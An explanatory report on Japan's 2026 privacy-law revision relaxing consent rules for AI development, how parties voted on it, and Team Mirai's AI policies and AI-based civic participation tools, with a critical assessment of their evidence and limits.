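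The regulator gave two reasons for the change. Companies increasingly need to combine and analyse their data, and statistics that cannot be connected to a particular person are unlikely to harm anyone's rights. The second reason resembles the one behind Article 30-4. In both cases the law drops the consent requirement because the machine's use of the material is not supposed to harm the protected interest, whether that is the market for a novel or a patient's privacy.

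The revision also strengthened enforcement by introducing surcharges for some violations and making it easier for the regulator to issue orders. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, discussed the bill in a May interview, Business Lawyers' *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). He saw it as an attempt to balance looser and stricter rules, and most welcomed the stronger enforcement. The regulator had issued only one emergency order in 20 years because the legal threshold was so high. But Uga thought the regulator should not normally have to issue a formal recommendation before an order, since information leaked online is hard to remove completely.

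The parties divided as follows in the upper house:

| Vote on 10 July 2026 | Parties |
|---|---|
| In favour | LDP, Ishin, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai |
| Against | Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Communists, Sanseito, Reiwa, Social Democrats, Okinawa no Kaze |

The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, published the fullest list of opponents. They included Okinawa no Kaze, a small group from Okinawa, and Sanseito, a right-wing populist party, so the opposition did not come only from the left.

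The exception's official purpose was to make Japan more competitive in AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*. The LDP had counted on the revision in its plans for AI. Jiji Press did not report separate reasons for Team Mirai or the Democratic Party for the People. Team Mirai had campaigned in 2025 on using AI to raise economic growth, which is consistent with its vote but does not explain how it weighed growth against consent.

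The Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists argued that the government had not dispelled concerns that the revision could disadvantage the public, Jiji Press reported. The Communists gave the most detailed reasons. Shimbun Akahata reported that Mikishi Daimon said in the committee debate on 8 July that the bill would hollow out the principle of consent, which he traced to the constitutional right to privacy. He also objected that the bill contained nothing to stop discriminatory profiling by AI, and that business lobbying had narrowed the surcharges and kept out a system for consumer groups to sue on victims' behalf. The other parties that voted no may not have shared these reasons.

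In the lower house on 27 May, Akira Nagatsuma accused the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, of doing whatever businesses wanted, according to the magazine FACTA. Nagatsuma, the Constitutional Democrats' policy chief in 2024, by then belonged to the Centrist Reform Alliance, their joint lower-house party with Komeito. FACTA also reported that the Japan Medical Association had called the change "extremely dangerous".

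The regulator's argument that the risk is low applies to the finished statistics or model, but the critics were also worried about an earlier stage, when a hospital could hand over medical records with patients' names still attached. Even if a model revealed nothing about any patient, a leak from the developer's copy of the records could do serious harm. The security and deletion rules address this danger, but patients who were never asked for consent have to rely on companies to follow the rules and on the regulator to notice violations. The regulator was still working out the detailed rules in October 2026, and the main provisions take effect within two years of the law's promulgation.

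The Constitutional Democrats usually supported new uses of personal data when they considered the safeguards sufficient, but the vote marked a limit to that support. In 2025 they had backed a law to promote the use of information from civil court cases, after adding a resolution that asked for better protection of personal data. They had also voted for a law allowing investigators to order communications companies to hand over electronic data such as emails, after obtaining a one-year limit on orders that keep such demands secret and a provision that investigators take particular care not to collect personal information unrelated to a case.

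Komeito's vote is harder to interpret. Leaving the coalition in October 2025 freed it to oppose government bills, but it still supported some. On 9 June 2026, a month before the data vote, it joined the LDP, Ishin and the Constitutional Democrats in committee to support a bill revising the economic security law. Shimbun Akahata attacked the bill partly on privacy grounds. In October 2024, when it was still in government, Komeito had already called for comprehensive regulation of high risks to human rights.

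Komeito's new ties with the Constitutional Democrats may also have mattered, since the two parties voted the same way on both bills. That influence can't be separated from Komeito's own concerns about privacy without a fuller explanation from the party. Komeito seems more likely to have gained the freedom to act on an existing concern than to have changed its mind about AI.

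## What did Takahiro Anno and Team Mirai propose?

Like the LDP, Team Mirai wanted Japan to use far more AI in business, schools, hospitals and public services. It also wanted AI to help the public shape legislation. Its 2025 manifesto contained less about regulating the companies that build AI than the LDP's 2024 white paper did.

The party had no seat when the AI Promotion Act passed, so it could not vote on it.

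### The electoral record

Anno first ran for office in 2024, at age 33, as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo with no party organisation behind him. He came fifth out of 56 candidates, with 154,638 votes. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Schneier and Sanders (2026), who had already featured him in a book on AI and democracy, attribute much of the attention he received to his use of AI during the campaign.

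In July 2025 Team Mirai won more than 1.5 million votes, about 2.6 per cent, and Anno took its one seat in the House of Councillors. The party did better in the lower-house election of February 2026, winning eleven seats after aiming for five, according to HuffPost Korea, which interviewed Anno that August. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), a second article by Schneier and Sanders, puts its vote at nearly four million. The party did especially well among voters with no party loyalty, winning 11 per cent of their proportional votes. But because the LDP had a new majority, the government did not need Team Mirai's votes in the lower house.

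### AI in the 2025 manifesto

The party set out its programme in *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版* (2025), or "Policy Manifesto, Explained by Theme". It described AI as the key to Japan's economic growth and pointed out that fewer than a fifth of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work. Its main proposals for industry were:

- tax relief on AI equipment, software and training, mainly for small and medium-sized firms;
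- retraining in AI-related skills for about a million people a year;
- 300 billion yen a year to encourage data centres, and 200 billion for retraining;
- support for Japanese large language models, for instance through a consortium of developers;
- special zones for testing self-driving vehicles and other new technology on real streets.

The data-centre money alone is more than the LDP's planned AI request of 2026, which works out at 200 billion yen a year, although the two do not cover the same things. AI was still a fairly small item in the manifesto, since the party also wanted to spend 7 trillion yen a year on lowering social insurance contributions and 3 trillion on a tax cut for families with children. It would borrow for the early investments, as far as the bond market allowed, and find permanent funding over about ten years.

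The manifesto also estimated that AI would add as much electricity demand as 2.9 million Japanese households. It proposed keeping fossil-fuel plants for the time being and having at least 25 nuclear reactors running by 2030.

The party wanted every pupil to have an "AI learning assistant" that adjusts exercises to the pupil's level and responds to questions with hints. Schools would begin with tools based on existing products such as ChatGPT, then move to Japanese systems running on government cloud servers to protect personal data. The party also proposed a 50 billion yen public fund for education start-ups and a round-the-clock AI counselling service that would refer serious cases to specialists. It did not want to wait for perfect rules, so pilot schools would try the tools while officials revised the guidelines. As evidence, it cited a Nigerian programme in which pupils covered about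 two years of material in six weeks of after-school sessions, though this was one programme in a very different school system. The manifesto paid less attention to Ishin's later concern that pupils would let AI do their thinking.

The manifesto dealt with AI's mistakes most directly in its proposals on medicine. Japan has more CT and MRI scanners per person than any other OECD country but few radiologists, who each handle three to four times as many scans as radiologists in Europe or the United States. The party wanted to subsidise software that helps doctors read scans and to pay hospitals a temporary supplement for using it. It also wanted rules on who is responsible when the software flags something wrongly or misses a disease, along with checks on the software's performance and the quality of its training data.

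The party promised to let people complete procedures for public services by smartphone, and it called for online voting. Under its plan for automatic tax filing, the government's online portal would collect information on income and deductions from banks, brokers, insurers and public bodies. The taxpayer would check the result, give consent and file with one click, and could choose to have any tax owed debited automatically. The same approach would let officials notify people of benefits they had not known to apply for.

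Some of these plans depended on sensitive data. The party wanted to link the records of schools, welfare offices and medical institutions so that AI could alert officials to children and families who might need help. It promised to link the data without identifying individuals, and to set up proper procedures for personal information, such as asking for consent. But officials would have to identify a family to contact it, and the manifesto did not explain when, or on whose authority, they would do so. A year later the party voted for the bill that relaxed consent rules for AI development.

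### Safety and regulation in the manifesto

The manifesto's most direct reference to AI safety is in a passage on industrial competitiveness. The party said that Europe, the United States and China usually write international standards, and proposed that Japanese officials, companies and researchers work together to influence them, to help Japanese firms compete. It listed AI safety, sustainability and biodiversity among the areas where this mattered, but did not describe what the rules on safety should require. It also promised guidelines to help companies protect their information when they adopt AI.

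Team Mirai asked the government to plan for sudden economic change from AI as well as gradual trends, and sketched two scenarios for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In the first, AI relieves Japan's labour shortage and tax revenue rises sharply, but most of the gains go to a small part of the population, so the government considers a basic income or another broad safety net. In the second, office workers fear for their jobs and stop spending, which sets off a financial crisis and divides society. The party's suggested responses to the crisis included emergency lending, public spending, and international cooperation to manage AI technology.

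These scenarios are unusual in an election manifesto and show that the party took the scale of the possible change seriously. They deal mainly with economic consequences and much less with how developers should prevent accidents or misuse. The themed edition of the manifesto contains nothing on copyright, deepfakes or disinformation, and proposes no duties or penalties for AI developers. The party also published a longer, detailed version, so it may have had policies that this edition leaves out. Still, Team Mirai, though led by an AI engineer, gave these subjects less prominence than the LDP's 2024 white paper did.

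### How the party uses AI in politics

Anno's 2024 campaign trained an AI avatar on his manifesto, and the avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters during a continuous 17-day livestream. In 2025 the party ran a telephone version and advertised it in its official election bulletin. Such an avatar lets a candidate with few staff explain policies to thousands of people, but voters' questions do not by themselves change the policies.

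For that the party uses a different system. Anno had posted his 2024 manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers propose and review changes to each other's code, and invited the public to edit it. Few voters know how to use GitHub, so his team built a chatbot called Idobata. The process now has four steps:

1. A voter reads the manifesto online and asks the chatbot about a policy or objects to it.
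2. The chatbot turns the conversation into a specific proposed change and files it on GitHub, where anyone can see it.
3. Anno decides whether to accept the change.
4. The voter can follow the proposal and see the outcome.

One proposal from before the chatbot shows how this can work. In July 2024 a GitHub user suggested that Anno's platform include public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to babies. Anno accepted the change within a day. The party's 2025 manifesto also includes the vaccine among those for which it would extend subsidies to pregnant women. Schneier and Sanders report that the funding later became national policy, but they do not trace how the government reached its decision. Anno also held no office when he adopted the idea, so the example is better evidence of a voter's influence on Anno than on the government.

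The chatbot greatly increased the number of suggestions, but the party accepted few of them. The first full version of the 2025 manifesto attracted about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them through Idobata. The party accepted 348, compared with the 87 changes Anno accepted in 2024. It accepted 190 of the chatbot's suggestions, or about 2 per cent, and most of the roughly 200 that people filed directly. This difference may arise partly because people who already use GitHub write more precise proposals, and some of their changes may have been technical corrections, as some were in 2024.

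The party also uses AI to interview people. Staff choose a topic and share a link on social media. The AI begins with a broad question, asks for reasons, and then tests the answer against specific cases. In one 40-minute session on a bill to reduce the number of Diet seats, it asked whether the person's view would change if the cut applied only to proportional seats. The person would not discuss the details and insisted that the Diet needed to prove it could reform itself. The party publishes the sessions anonymously and uses AI to summarise them. For that bill, the AI condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings, with references to individual sessions.

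By 7 December 2025, the app's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews and about 5,000 hours of use. That averages more than half an hour per interview, yet Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short. The total hours may include time when people left the page open without using it.

Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Assembly") is one of two other tools that publish information about politicians' work. It has a page for each bill before the Diet, with a summary, its progress, related news, the party's position where it has one, and a chatbot for questions. The party counted 440,000 views in the two days after the tool's release in October 2025. Readers can also submit opinions. Anno told HuffPost Korea that the party had used some of these in Diet questions and that the government's answers had led to a change in policy, but he did not name the policy.

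Marumie, the other tool, publishes the party's finances. The manifesto proposed a more ambitious system for the whole Diet. Software would collect spending data directly from parties' bank accounts and members' credit cards, so the public could see spending almost as it happened. It would also compare politicians' financial reports with public records, such as government tenders, to make suspicious connections easier to find.

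The party pays for some of this work with its public subsidy. The subsidy was roughly $1 million after the party won its first seat and about $5 million after the 2026 election. Team Mirai makes the code available to others, and Anno calls it a "utility party" that provides infrastructure for the whole political system. The Democratic Party for the People has launched its own version of a Team Mirai app that awards volunteers points for campaigning. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the LDP had agreed to start using Mirai Gikai and Marumie.

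### Anno on AI risk since July 2025

Anno's public warnings in 2026 dealt with jobs and security. On 8 July, in the upper house's special committee on digital affairs, he questioned the government about unemployment caused by AI. According to J-CAST News, he repeatedly used *gyurareru*, internet slang derived from "singularity", for having one's work or role taken over by AI. Later that month he said in a television interview that AI's effects could equal or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that people can now buy "thinking intelligence" cheaply, which will change the state and affect policy in many fields, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*.

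Anno told HuffPost Korea in August that AI had made cyberattacks much cheaper and easier and made it possible to automate disinformation. He wanted Japan to put suitable resources into defending against both, since security debates tend to focus on troops and equipment. By October he was saying that Japan had to respond quickly because AI models with strong cyberattack abilities were spreading and data leaks kept occurring, ITmedia reported.

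Disinformation was absent from the themed manifesto but had become one of Anno's concerns within about a year. In the HuffPost interview, he treated it as a matter of national defence and did not propose rules for the companies whose models make it easy to produce. The LDP's AI subcommittee had gone further in May, when it raised the possibility of penalties and a reporting duty.

Anno has been more critical of how the government uses AI. In late November 2026 he criticized Govbot, an official chatbot that answers questions about public services and cost about 540 million yen. According to the TV Asahi report *5.4億円の行政相談システム AI活用1時間で作成できたと問題提起* (テレ朝NEWS, 2026), Govbot opens with a menu of 17 categories and matches keywords to a list of prepared answers, some of them out of date. Anno supported the idea but thought the service made poor use of AI and gave too much wrong information. In a livestream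 he used AI to build what he presented as an equivalent in about an hour.

The demonstration was a fair criticism of outdated design and cost. It did not show that a ministry could run such a service for the price of an hour's work, because a public service also needs security, maintenance and someone responsible for wrong answers. It illustrates the party's usual method of building a prototype first and arguing about policy afterwards.

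### Does the model make politics more open?

Schneier and Sanders see Team Mirai as a leading example of people using AI to strengthen democracy. They cite an institute at Waseda University that rated the party's 2025 manifesto the best of any party's on criteria including clarity, specificity and civic participation. However, much of their evidence comes from Anno and the party's own dashboards, and it measures activity better than influence.

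Schneier and Sanders report that Team Mirai received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions during the 2026 campaign. The party then opposed the consumption tax cut that the major parties were promising, and offered lower social insurance contributions and tax relief for families instead. Schneier and Sanders present this as a position the party reached after considering the public's suggestions. But both alternatives were already in its 2025 manifesto, as its two most expensive promises. The consultation may have confirmed or refined the policy, but it is not good evidence that voters created it.

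Participants are also unlikely to resemble the electorate. The party's supporters are disproportionately young and urban, and an online tool attracts people with the time and confidence to use it. Anno accepts this, and told Schneier and Sanders that he uses the tools to discover a wider range of views, not to count votes. That is reasonable as long as the party does not later cite participant numbers as proof of public support.

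Another weakness is that one person can submit many opinions to Mirai Gikai. The party plans to deal with this by checking identities through My Number. This would make it harder for a small group to flood the system, but would not bring in people who never use it. It would also connect the national identity system to a site that collects political opinions, so users would need to trust that nobody could trace an opinion back to them.

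The AI could distort what people say. The manifesto gave it the role of a neutral organiser of debate and left final decisions to humans. But an AI that chooses the follow-up questions and writes the summary can still influence those decisions, for example by leaving out an unusual objection. Anno has since acknowledged that the tools may be systematically biased. Publishing the code and the interviews lets outsiders look for such errors, which is more than most parties offer for their private meetings. Somebody would still have to compare thousands of messages with the summary, and neither article by Schneier and Sanders mentions an independent audit.

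Team Mirai's aims for the Diet go beyond efficiency. The cross-party proposals on Masaaki Taira's website called for the Diet to raise its own productivity through AI, as it tells ministries and companies to do, and to strengthen its capacity to make policy and supervise the government. Team Mirai began from the complaint that the public has too little say while the Diet is writing a law. It also proposed experiments with prediction markets, in which people would bet on a policy's effects, such as how many more births a family tax cut would produce.

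Team Mirai's manifesto praised Join, a Taiwanese government website where any proposal with more than 5,000 supporters must receive an official reply. But after visiting Taiwan, Anno reported that use of Join had declined, and that it had lost engineering support and its best-known champion when the digital minister Audrey Tang left office. He concluded that such tools must work without a charismatic leader, and that people will stop taking part unless they see results. Team Mirai's own tools still depended heavily on Anno in late 2025, when he was both the lead engineer on some of them and the judge of which proposals entered the manifesto.
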